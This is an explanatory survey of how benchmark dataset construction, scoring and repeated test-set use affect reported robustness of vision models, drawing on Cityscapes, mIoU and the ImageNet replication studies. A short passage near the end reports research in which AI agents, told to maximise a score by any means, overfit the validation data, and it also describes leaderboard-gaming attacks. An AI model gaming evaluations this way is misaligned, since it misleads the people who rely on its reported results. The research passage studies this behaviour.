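# How benchmark dataset construction shapes the reported robustness of vision models

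## How a street-scene benchmark is built and what a robustness number means

A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a description of what the image shows. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of images, a reference answer for each image (its label) and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers train the model on some of the images and test it on others, which normally come from the same cameras and were labeled by the same annotators. The resulting in-domain score measures how well the model handles images similar to its training data. It is a poor predictor of how well the model will handle fog or a city on another continent, so researchers also test models on images that differ from the training data. They call a model robust if its score on these images, the shifted score, stays high.

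A robustness result depends on both the model and the choices of the people who made the datasets, including where they drove, which objects they named, and which images they kept for testing. The same model could have appeared more or less robust if they had chosen differently. Street scenes are good for studying this effect because driving systems have to cope with bad conditions and because Cityscapes, one of the field's most popular datasets, is unusually well documented. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded most of their choices, and often their reasons, in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*.

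### Labelling every pixel and scoring the result

The task is semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image. The output is a map the size of the photograph, with a class in place of each colour value. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii, 2023), a survey of two decades of work, separates "things", which one can count (cars, pedestrians), from "stuff", which makes up the layout of the scene (road, sky, vegetation). Semantic segmentation does not separate individual members of a class, so several pedestrians who overlap in the picture form one patch of person pixels.

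To score a map, one compares it with a map that a human annotator drew. The obvious measure is the share of pixels on which the two agree, and it works badly on streets, where road and buildings fill most of the picture. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, put buses at 0.235% of the Cityscapes training pixels and bicycles at 0.414%. A model could miss every one of them and lose almost nothing. PASCAL VOC, an early object-recognition challenge, tried averaging the accuracy class by class in 2007. That measure ignored false positives, as Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, recount, so a model could paint a class too generously and get away with it. In 2008 the challenge switched to intersection over union (IoU), and its mean over classes has been the standard score since:

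mIoU = (1/C) Σ TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here C is the number of classes, and the sum runs over them. For each class, TP (true positives) counts the pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, FP (false positives) counts the pixels it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) counts the pixels in the class that it misses. A perfect map scores 1, or 100%.

Benchmarks usually add up TP, FP and FN over the whole test set before computing IoU. Suppose a test set shows two buses in separate images. One is close to the camera and covers 100,000 pixels, of which the model finds 90,000. The other is far away and covers 1,000 pixels, all of which the model misses. With no false positives, the pooled IoU for buses is 90,000/101,000, or 89%. Scoring each image separately and then averaging gives 45%. Object sizes in real street images can vary even more. Wang and colleagues show a car in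 one driving dataset whose front wheel alone covers around 600,000 pixels, and another car in the same dataset that covers about 1,000.

Cityscapes gives each of its 19 classes equal weight, so rare classes can have a large effect on the total score. Buses account for 5.3% of it, about 22 times their share of the training pixels, and if their IoU falls from 50% to zero, mIoU falls by 2.6 points. The pooled bus score depends mostly on the few buses that happened to be near the camera, so a one-point gap between two models can depend on a handful of vehicles. Models also perform worst on rare classes. FCN-8s, an early segmentation network that Cordts and colleagues trained as a baseline, reached 97.4% on road and 92.6% on cars but 48.6% on buses and 35.3% on trucks, for an mIoU of 65.3%.

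To counter the bias toward large objects, Cordts and colleagues added a second score that gives more weight to each correct or missed pixel of a small object and less to each pixel of a large one. They tested it on the reference labels, shrunk by a factor of eight and then enlarged again. Over the eight classes with countable instances, the resized labels average 91.9% on ordinary IoU and 82.8% on the weighted version. The standard score understates the loss of detail that a driver would care about, such as distant people and bicycles.

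On the available evidence, the way scores are averaged mostly doesn't change which model ranks first. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and found that scores were lower when averaged by image or by object, but the order of the models changed only slightly. Their combined ranking leaves out the two night-time datasets, so it is weak evidence about rankings under distribution shift.

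Benchmarks also calculate mIoU differently. Cityscapes excludes "void" pixels, which annotators could not assign to a class. *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts void as one of its 32 classes and gives zero to any class absent from both the labels and the predictions. Each class absent from the labels therefore lowers the maximum possible mIoU by 3.1 points. Because of these differences, mIoU scores from that benchmark and from Cityscapes are not directly comparable.

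### The making of Cityscapes

The Cityscapes team drove a car with a stereo camera behind the windscreen through 50 cities, mostly in Germany and some in neighbouring countries, and recorded several hundred thousand frames. The location was a choice, and other teams have since filmed in India and the United States or gathered street images worldwide. The team also chose the weather. They recorded in spring, summer and autumn and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought required specialised methods and datasets. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes the resulting images as daytime scenes with good weather overall.

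The camera recorded 17 frames a second with 16 bits of brightness range, and the team compressed these to 8-bit images for compatibility with older datasets. They adjusted each image's brightness curve separately to make labeling easier, and report that this worked but made the images look less realistic. Every baseline in the paper used the 8-bit version.

The team then picked 5,000 images by hand from 27 of the cities for fine labelling, looking for a high diversity of objects, backgrounds and layouts. For coarse labelling, they collected 20,000 images from the other 23 cities, taking one every 20 seconds or 20 metres, whichever came first. The finely labelled images, the only ones used for testing, are therefore not a random sample of driving. They average 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles each, against 0.8 and 4.1 in KITTI, an older dataset from less busy suburban streets. Part of that difference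 comes from the inner-city setting and part may come from the hand-picking, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

Fine annotation took more than an hour and a half per image, while coarse annotation took less than seven minutes. Annotators outlined objects as polygons, from the back of the scene to the front, following rules made for the dataset. Anything visible through a hole in an object gets that object's label, so a driver seen through a windscreen is labelled "car". Someone pushing a bicycle is a "person", and someone on it is a "rider". A van is a "car" if its cabin and cargo space share one body and a "truck" if they do not. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% after excluding void, so even the fine set may contain some label errors.

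The Cityscapes team defined 30 classes but scores only 19, leaving out those that were too rare, such as caravans, trailers, tunnels and guard rails. Besides frequency, the team considered relevance to driving, annotation effort and compatibility with existing datasets. *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts* (2022) merges the class lists of Cityscapes and three other driving datasets into 70 categories, which shows how much freedom the team had in choosing classes.

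Last, the team divided the 5,000 images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 1,525 for testing. They kept the test labels private, so outsiders submit predictions to a server and get back scores. Each city falls entirely within one of the three sets. Dividing the frames at random would have been simpler, but it would have put the same city in both training and test data. The team also balanced the sets by city size, region and time of year, so models are tested on new cities that are similar in kind to those in the training data. Holding out all the small eastern towns, for example, would have been a harder test.

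Cordts and colleagues checked the balance by training a network on the 500 validation images and scoring it on eight slices of the test set, chosen for the extremes of each property. City size and region hardly mattered, as those scores stayed within 1.5 points, but time of year did. Images from the end of the year scored 3.8 points above the test set as a whole, and images from cold days 4.5 points above. The team suspects the softer light of cloudy autumn days, but temperature is only a stand-in for cloud, so the cause remains a hypothesis. The two best models in the paper's comparison were 0.7 points apart, so filming in different months could have moved a score by several times the gap between them.

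The choice of dataset can also change how models rank. The DPN network ranked second on PASCAL VOC and sixth on Cityscapes, while FCN-8s ranked last on PASCAL VOC and third on Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues point to image size. Cityscapes contains many small, distant objects, and the models that did worse had mostly shrunk the images to save memory. DPN worked at a third of the full resolution. The choice of cameras and scenes therefore favoured models that kept more resolution over those that saved memory.

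### Shifts in images, in frequencies and in meanings

A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produced the test data. Researchers use inconsistent terms for the kinds of shift, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. If x is the image and y is the label, the training and test data each have a joint distribution P(x, y), which factors as P(y|x)P(x) or as P(x|y)P(y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

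In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, while the correct label for a given image, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when a road looks different but its correct label is still "road".

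In prior probability shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while each class looks the same as before. Moreo (2025) also calls this label shift in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. A street, for example, has many more pedestrians on a market day than early on a Sunday, but pedestrians look the same on both days.

This kind of shift changes mIoU even if the model's error rates for each class stay the same. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pixels are bicycle, and the model finds 80% of them but wrongly labels 200 other pixels as bicycle. The IoU for bicycles is 800/(1,000 + 200), or 67%. If bicycles cover only 250 pixels and both error rates stay the same, the model finds 200 of them and still produces about 200 false positives. The IoU is then 200/(250 + 200), or 44%, a drop of 22 points.

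Concept shift is a change in what a label means: the same image now has a different correct answer. *ParisLuco3D* (2023), which presents a street dataset recorded with a laser scanner, notes that of two older datasets one counts bicycle lanes as road and the other as sidewalk. In Cityscapes it depends on the kerb. A lane that only a painted line separates from the cars is road, and a lane behind a kerb is sidewalk. A model that has learned one convention loses points under the other for every such pixel, and it seems wrong to call that a lack of robustness. (*ParisLuco3D* calls this change of meaning "label shift", Moreo's name for a change in frequencies. Readers of this literature have to check each time.)

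Tests on real data usually mix all of these. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* tests Cityscapes models on images from Indian cities and on images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. It keeps to the 19 Cityscapes classes to concentrate on covariate shift, but the classes may still occur at different frequencies, and another team's annotators may have distinguished them differently.

When the class lists differ, researchers also need a class mapping, a table that translates one list into the other, and the translation can lose information. *U-SEG* (2026) maps between Cityscapes and VIPER, a driving dataset rendered from a video game. VIPER's "infrastructure" class covers walls, overpasses and street lights, so the Cityscapes class "wall" can become "infrastructure". No Cityscapes class fits "infrastructure", so it becomes void in the other direction. Whether a wall counts toward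 the score therefore depends on which dataset supplied the training images.

### Four ways to state a robustness result

Published robustness results come in four common forms. The plainest is the shifted score itself. The drop is the in-domain score minus the shifted score, and the ratio is the shifted score divided by the in-domain score. A gain over a baseline is the shifted score of an improved model minus that of the model it started from. The four can disagree, as two invented models show:

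| | In-domain mIoU | Shifted mIoU | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 56 | 24 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 70 | 52.5 | 17.5 | 0.75 |

Model A has the higher shifted score, while model B has the smaller drop and the better ratio. Suppose A was developed from a baseline with a shifted score of 54 and B from one with 45. A's gain is then 2 points and B's is 7.5, so B's result looks more impressive in a paper, even though A is the better choice for the shifted conditions.

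*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) makes the same point by comparing a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. It defines relative robustness as the gain over a baseline, and effective robustness as the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its in-domain accuracy predicts.

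Such disagreements occur in practice. Liu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-aware Unified Model for Instance Segmentation*, changed the lighting of Cityscapes images. One model lost 1.28 points and another lost 1.10, but the first model's relative loss was smaller, 1.69% against 1.80%, because it started from a higher score (the figures imply roughly 76 against 61). In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), two widely used segmentation networks, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer, both score an mIoU of 0.26 on Cityscapes images under severe artificial darkness. DeepLabV3+ had the best score on the clean images, 0.77. The two networks tie on shifted score, but SegFormer has the smaller drop, only because it scored lower on the clean images.

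The main trouble with drops and ratios is that a model can improve them by doing badly in daylight, so they are nearly impossible to interpret without the two scores behind them. A control experiment in the Cityscapes paper provides an extreme example. Cordts and colleagues took the most frequent label at each pixel position in the training data and submitted that same map as the answer for every test image. The map scores 10.1%. It would still score 10.1% if the test images were covered in noise, giving a drop of zero and a ratio of 1.00.

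Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, trained DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes images repainted in the styles of various paintings. Their robustness score, the average mIoU over many artificial corruptions divided by the mIoU on clean images, rose from 27.08% to 53.91%. The clean mIoU fell, which raises the ratio by itself, but it would have had to halve to account for the whole rise, and the paper describes only a modest loss. Most of the improvement therefore came from higher mIoU on corrupted images. The loss on clean images was largest for rare classes.

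A gain has a different weakness, since it grows when the baseline is poor. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) addresses this by reporting a "Gain" column beside the mIoU, which is 49.5% for its method on bad-weather images. The word "ratio" also needs care. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where road users will move next, divides a reference model's error by the tested model's error, so a ratio above 1 means that the tested model had the lower error. It measures stability separately, by comparing a model with its counterpart trained without the shift.

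### Which evidence tests which choice

To find out how much a construction choice matters, researchers change it and hold as much else fixed as possible. To test the effect of collection, they can gather a fresh test set using the original procedure, add rain or darkness to existing images, or score models on a dataset that another team filmed elsewhere. Comparisons across many models show whether in-domain scores predicted the results, and audits of pretraining data show whether the models had already seen the supposedly new conditions. For labelling, researchers correct the labels or redraw the classes and rescore the same predictions. For splitting, they divide the same images again, by place or by time. The split also determines which images researchers use to choose between models, so theory about the repeated use of a test set and audits of how published papers select their models are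 also relevant.

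## Theory: how far repeated use of a test set can inflate a score

A model that scores 80 on a published test set may score only 74 on new images. Some of the drop may reflect a real difference between the two sets of images, which is what researchers want a robustness result to measure. Some may be luck, because any finite test set suits some models better than others by chance. The rest may be benchmark overfitting. Developers try many versions of a model and keep those that do well on the published test set, and some of the resulting gains vanish on new data of the same kind.

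Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the difference between a model's scores on the published and new test sets as a sum. Let S be the published test set and D the process that produced it, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its process. The model's score on S is s(S), and s(D) is the average score it would get on infinitely many images from D.

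s(S) − s(S′) = [s(S) − s(D)] + [s(D) − s(D′)] + [s(D′) − s(S′)]

The first bracket combines sampling error on the old test set with any overfitting to that test set. The middle bracket is the real difference between the test sets. The last bracket is only sampling error, because nobody had seen the new images when they built the model.

When a model scores differently on an old and a new test set, sampling error is the easiest cause to estimate. For 10,000 test images, Recht and colleagues put it at no more than one point either way, with 95% confidence. A single model's two scores can't show whether the rest of the gap comes from overfitting or from a real difference between the test sets, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from different years. Later developers had more earlier results to learn from, so if overfitting were the cause, their models should lose some of their lead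 on new data. They did not lose any on a rebuilt test set for ImageNet, the standard photo-classification benchmark. However, this comparison can't distinguish a harder test set from overfitting that inflated every model's score equally.

A cleaner design draws both test sets at random from one pool, so D and D′ are the same and the middle bracket is zero. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, does this by scoring submissions on one part of the test data during a competition and on another part at the end. The makers of a street-scene benchmark could do the same by withholding a random selection of their cities.

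### A bound for models fixed in advance

Take one model and n independent test images, and give each image a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the average score is far from its expected value:

P(|s(S) − s(D)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate chances, or 2k exp(−2nε²). This step is called the union bound. Setting the result equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

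ε = sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of their true values. For 100 models and δ = 0.05, the error bound ε is 9.1 points with 500 images (the size of the Cityscapes validation set) and 2.0 points with 10,000. The bound grows slowly with the number of models. Testing 10,000 models on the 500 images raises it only to 11.4 points. Halving the bound for a given number of models takes four times as many images.

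The formula is conservative. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) did an exact calculation for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, assuming that every model is 75.6% accurate. They found that one could test 257,397 models and still have a 95% chance that every model's score is within one percentage point of its true accuracy. The formula guarantees this for only about 550 models. The error bounds differ much less, since for 257,397 models the formula gives 1.3 points, compared with one point from the exact calculation.

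Comparing two models on the same images is also more precise than these figures suggest, because a hard image tends to lower both scores. Even so, a small gap is often weak evidence that one model is better. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) compared the top ten submissions from the public ranking of a Kaggle photo-quality contest on 8,400 other test images. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could distinguish only the eighth- and ninth-ranked submissions from the leader.

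### Why millions of pixels are a small sample

The bound applies to a score averaged over images, such as the share of images a classifier gets right or an IoU computed for each image and then averaged. It doesn't directly apply to pooled mIoU, which is computed from totals over the whole test set. A few images can supply most of a class's pixels, as with the near and the distant bus, so a validation set of 500 images can be a very small sample of buses.

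Pixels can't be counted as separate samples in this bound because they are not independent. A model that mistakes a van for a truck gets thousands of neighbouring pixels wrong at once. Five hundred images of two million pixels each contain a billion pixels, and setting n to a billion would wrongly shrink the bound for 100 models to 0.006 points.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which is about people rating chatbot answers, gives the standard formula for correlated observations. If any two of n observations in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where σ² is the variance of a single observation. The group is worth n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent observations, and never more than 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, two million pixels are worth about 100 independent ones.

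Frames from the same drive are correlated too. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 validation frames from the driving dataset nuScenes, which come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If frames within a scene had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the 6,019 frames would estimate a score only as precisely as about 290 independent ones.

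The researchers solve this by resampling scenes with the bootstrap. They draw 150 scenes at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, keep every frame of each scene drawn, and recompute the score. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. To compare two methods, they score both on the same draws and compute an interval for the difference.

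The bootstrap also works for pooled mIoU, since one can sum the pixel counts over each draw and recompute the ratio. *Puzzle* (2026), a paper on segmenting aerial images, does this by resampling whole scenes or video sequences. All six intervals for its method's gains are above zero, with the lowest starting at 1.35 points. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared several ways of computing intervals and found this percentile version of the bootstrap the most reliable across settings, while Hoeffding-type bounds gave very wide intervals.

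The bootstrap should resample drives if the claim is about new drives through the same cities, and cities if the claim is about new cities. Cityscapes has finely labelled images from only 27 cities, divided among three sets, so any interval for new cities is based on few units. With very few units, the bootstrap itself becomes unreliable. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that follow instructions, has just 19 original recordings to resample in one of its tests. Bootstrap intervals also treat the model as fixed, so they leave out variation from retraining it and do not correct for benchmark overfitting.

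### When earlier scores guide later models

The bound for k models assumes that developers fixed all of them before seeing any scores. In practice, developers look at one score and then decide what to build next, so the union bound has to cover every model they might have built under any sequence of scores. Mania and colleagues count up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models over k rounds, because the number of correct answers on n images can take n + 1 values. Replacing k with that number in the formula turns ln k into roughly k ln n, so the possible error grows to the order of sqrt(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

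Blum and Hardt show that an attacker can inflate a score by this much without looking at the images. Suppose each image has a hidden yes-or-no label. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and builds a final list by taking the kept lists' majority answer for each image.

With 500 images and 100 submissions, about 50 lists score above 50%, and on average they get 51.8% of the labels right. These small advantages add up in the vote, so the final list gets about 60% right, though it would still get 50% on new images. With 400 submissions, the vote reaches about 69%. The false gain nearly doubles, from 10 points to 19, while the bound for models fixed in advance rises only from 9.1 points to 9.8.

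Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard that used 4,000 labels. The final list of guesses scored well above chance on those labels but stayed at chance on 8,000 others. Honest developers don't submit random guesses, but as Mania and colleagues point out, the attack resembles the common practice of combining the models that did best on the test set.

More classes make the attack harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m classes, the worst-case inflation is at most on the order of the larger of sqrt(k/(mn)) and k/n, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Their result covers tasks with one label per example, so it does not directly apply to maps with a label for every pixel.

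Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reports a new submission's score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. This limits how much information random guessing yields. Each record is harder to beat by chance than the last, so k random submissions produce only about ln k records.

The general proof relies on limiting the number of possible sequences of feedback. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can improve by η only about 1/η times, which allows far fewer sequences than a leaderboard that reveals every score. With a suitable margin, the error in the reported best score is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if someone is trying to cheat. The drawback is that developers who fall short of the record never find out by how much. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality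 contest through a version of the Ladder, the top ten hardly changed.

### Why real benchmarks do better than the worst case

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting from repeated use of a test set.

One explanation is that the models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues took 66 ImageNet models and checked, for each pair, how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models' errors were independent. If two models succeed on nearly the same images, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy also overstates the other's, and the union bound counts the same sampling error twice. By accounting for this similarity, Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate scores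 for about four times as many models.

This changes the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of k. For 500 images, treating 100 models as 25 lowers it from 9.1 points to 8.3. Under the stronger assumption that models make independent errors on all but a set of easy images, the guarantee extends to about 10⁸ models, although real models do not quite satisfy that assumption. Mania and colleagues also prove a better bound for models chosen adaptively, if all the models a developer might have tried are sufficiently alike. They leave open whether the similarity extends beyond image classification.

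Another explanation is that people use feedback in limited ways. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder. Other theorists have modelled analysts who rely mainly on recent results and cannot exploit every past score. Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several of these explanations. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) studies the question experimentally by tuning all the competing models on the test set.

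### Richer feedback and automated researchers

The Ladder explanation assumes a single ranking, but segmentation papers usually report an IoU for every class, and robustness papers may add a column for each kind of weather. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria that users can weight as they like. A model with a mediocre average may be the best for someone who cares mostly about buses, so many more submissions can set a record under some weighting and reveal something about the test set.

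Allouah and Duchi study how large a test set must be to track, within a fixed accuracy, the best score under every weighting of the criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set only needs to grow as log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the test set has to grow as sqrt(k), even with the best possible reporting scheme. The theorem doesn't give a practical value for the constant, so we can't use it to tell whether the 19 Cityscapes classes are too many.

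They also attacked four benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten tasks. For each submission, they randomly assigned each question in advance to one of two existing models, and they combined the promising submissions by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it showed a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

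With only overall records, the final submission ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. With task scores, this happened in 95.2% of trials. The attacks were designed to deceive and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

Automated researchers could routinely make thousands of submissions to a test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets, including ImageNet, for up to several hundred rounds each. Scores on the reused validation data stayed close to scores on held-out data throughout.

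Their explanation is that a good strategy takes few words to describe. They compressed the agent's strategy at 41 points into prompts of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave each prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation data. At 38 points, the fresh agent matched the original to within 5%. A prompt that short can hold little information specific to particular validation images. The agents also did as well or better when the only feedback was whether a new model had beaten the previous best.

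Overfitting did appear when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents given short prompts reproduced none of those 38 results, so trying to reproduce a result this way can also serve as a test for overfitting.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a forest-type classifier in each of 200 rounds, all scored on the same 2,000 test examples. The simplest rule was to accept the best-scoring change if it beat the current version. This improved true accuracy by 7.04 points and overstated the improvement by only 0.43 points. The bound on overstatement for 1,600 models fixed in advance is 5.3 points.

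Yet 75 of the roughly 390 changes accepted over 30 runs (19%) brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. Some of these may have been real gains too small to detect, but the result is still a problem for papers that claim gains of a point or less, because a benchmark can measure total progress well even when many of the individual steps are noise.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, like the Ladder, restricts feedback. It tells the system only whether it may keep a change, and it requires more evidence as the number of rounds and accepted changes grows. In the same experiment, the system accepted no false improvements under this rule and still gained 7.02 points. Splitting the allowance for error evenly over all 1,600 comparisons also prevented false improvements, but it blocked so many real ones that the system gained only 2.35 points.

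## Rebuilding the test set and tuning on it: experiments on benchmark overfitting

Severe benchmark overfitting is possible in theory, but we need experiments to learn how much occurs when thousands of researchers reuse a test set for years. Researchers have collected new test images using the original procedure and re-evaluated old models on them. They have also deliberately tuned models on test data to see how much the scores rise.

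### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers took candidates from Tiny Images, the larger collection the original images came from, and kept the same mix of search keywords within each class. The original team had paid students to label the images, so two of the paper's authors, both graduate students, did the labeling for the new set. It has 2,000 images.

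For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for images uploaded around the same time as the originals. Like the ImageNet team, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class, and at least ten workers judged each image. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how plainly the picture shows the class. Every grid included a few original ImageNet images, so they could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in the old test set. They then sampled ten new images per class to match that distribution and removed mislabelled ones by hand, which gave them 10,000 images.

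Every model lost accuracy on the new images. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When allowed five guesses per image, that model fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the best model's score on the old images in 2013. Recht and colleagues retuned models and trained some on part of the new data, among other checks, but nothing they tried explained drops of this size.

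The order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model slipped to third place and the fourth moved up to first, with both at 72.2%, while ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, in 64th. Across the models, new accuracy followed old accuracy almost along a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

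On the line fitted to the CIFAR-10 results, a model with 95% accuracy on the original test images gets about 88% on the new ones, and a model with 85% gets about 71%.

### Why the slope matters

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats these drops as evidence that all the models had overfitted the old test sets. Recht and colleagues use the slope of the line to argue against this, since overfitting should shrink later models' lead on new images. If half of every gain on the old images came from overfitting, a model ten points better on those images would be only five points better on new ones, and the slope would be 0.5. The measured slopes are above one, so the better models' lead grew on the new images.

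A slope above one may sound as if newer models were more robust, but a harder test set can produce it without any such improvement. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which they don't offer as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each model has a skill s. The model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaged over all images, this gives

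accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / sqrt(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every model. Good models lose fewer percentage points because the harder set multiplies an error rate that was small to begin with. The published CIFAR-10 scores fit this closely. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker random-features model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. They lost 2.9 and 12.5 points, but both fell by 0.45 on the transformed scale. On ImageNet, AlexNet fell by 0.31 on that scale and the best model fell by 0.36.

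So the slope rules out severe overfitting that grows with each new generation of models, but is weaker evidence against mild overfitting of this kind. If harder images alone would produce a slope above one, some overfitting could lower the slope without bringing it below one. The slope also cannot reveal overfitting that inflated every score equally.

Their own explanation for the drops is that the new images are slightly harder. To test how much selection matters, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates:

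| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. The gap between the worst and best convolutional networks tested is about the same size, excluding AlexNet and models tuned to match it. A researcher who had built only the third set could have reported that ImageNet models generalize perfectly.

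The new test images may also be harder for models but not for people. In a small experiment with the CIFAR-10 images hardest for models, people classified the old and new ones about equally well.

### How a noisy filter made the copy harder

The matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original, since its average selection frequency (0.73) was even slightly above the original's (0.71). *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it was harder because each selection frequency was a noisy estimate from about ten workers, and matching on noisy estimates introduces bias.

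As an invented example, suppose workers select clear images 90% of the time and ambiguous images 50% of the time, and there are no other kinds. The original test set has already been filtered, so most of its images are clear, while most of the raw Flickr candidates are ambiguous. Ten workers judge every image, and we match the images that exactly eight of them selected. The probability of getting eight votes is 19.4% for a clear image and 4.4% for an ambiguous one.

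| | Original test set | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 800 | 200 |
| Ambiguous images | 200 | 800 |
| Clear images with eight votes | 155 | 39 |
| Ambiguous images with eight votes | 9 | 35 |
| True selection frequency of images with eight votes | 88% | 71% |

Both groups have a measured frequency of 80%. But nearly half of the matched Flickr images are ambiguous ones whose measured frequency was high by chance, compared with about one in twenty of the originals. If new workers judged the same images, the average would be 88% for the originals and 71% for the Flickr images. This is regression to the mean, in which an image chosen for a high measurement tends to measure closer to its group's average the next time. A model that gets 90% of clear images and 60% of ambiguous ones right would score 88% on the matched originals and 76% on the matched Flickr images. Its accuracy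 would appear to drop by 12 points, although both groups contain the same two kinds of image.

Using more workers per image reduces the bias but never fully removes it. Engstrom and colleagues show this for a simplified case where the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the candidate pool and Beta(α + 1, β) in the original set. With n workers per image, the frequencies in the copy follow a mixture of the two distributions, and the candidate pool's share of the mixture is (α + β)/(n + α + β). For α = β = 2, that share is 29% with 10 workers and 9% with 40.

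They then measured the real selection frequencies again, showing each image to 40 workers. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had seemed two points higher, was almost five points lower. Both averages were higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with good records. To rule out this difference as the cause, they also reanalysed the first study's data. When they matched images using five workers' judgements instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as the theory predicts.

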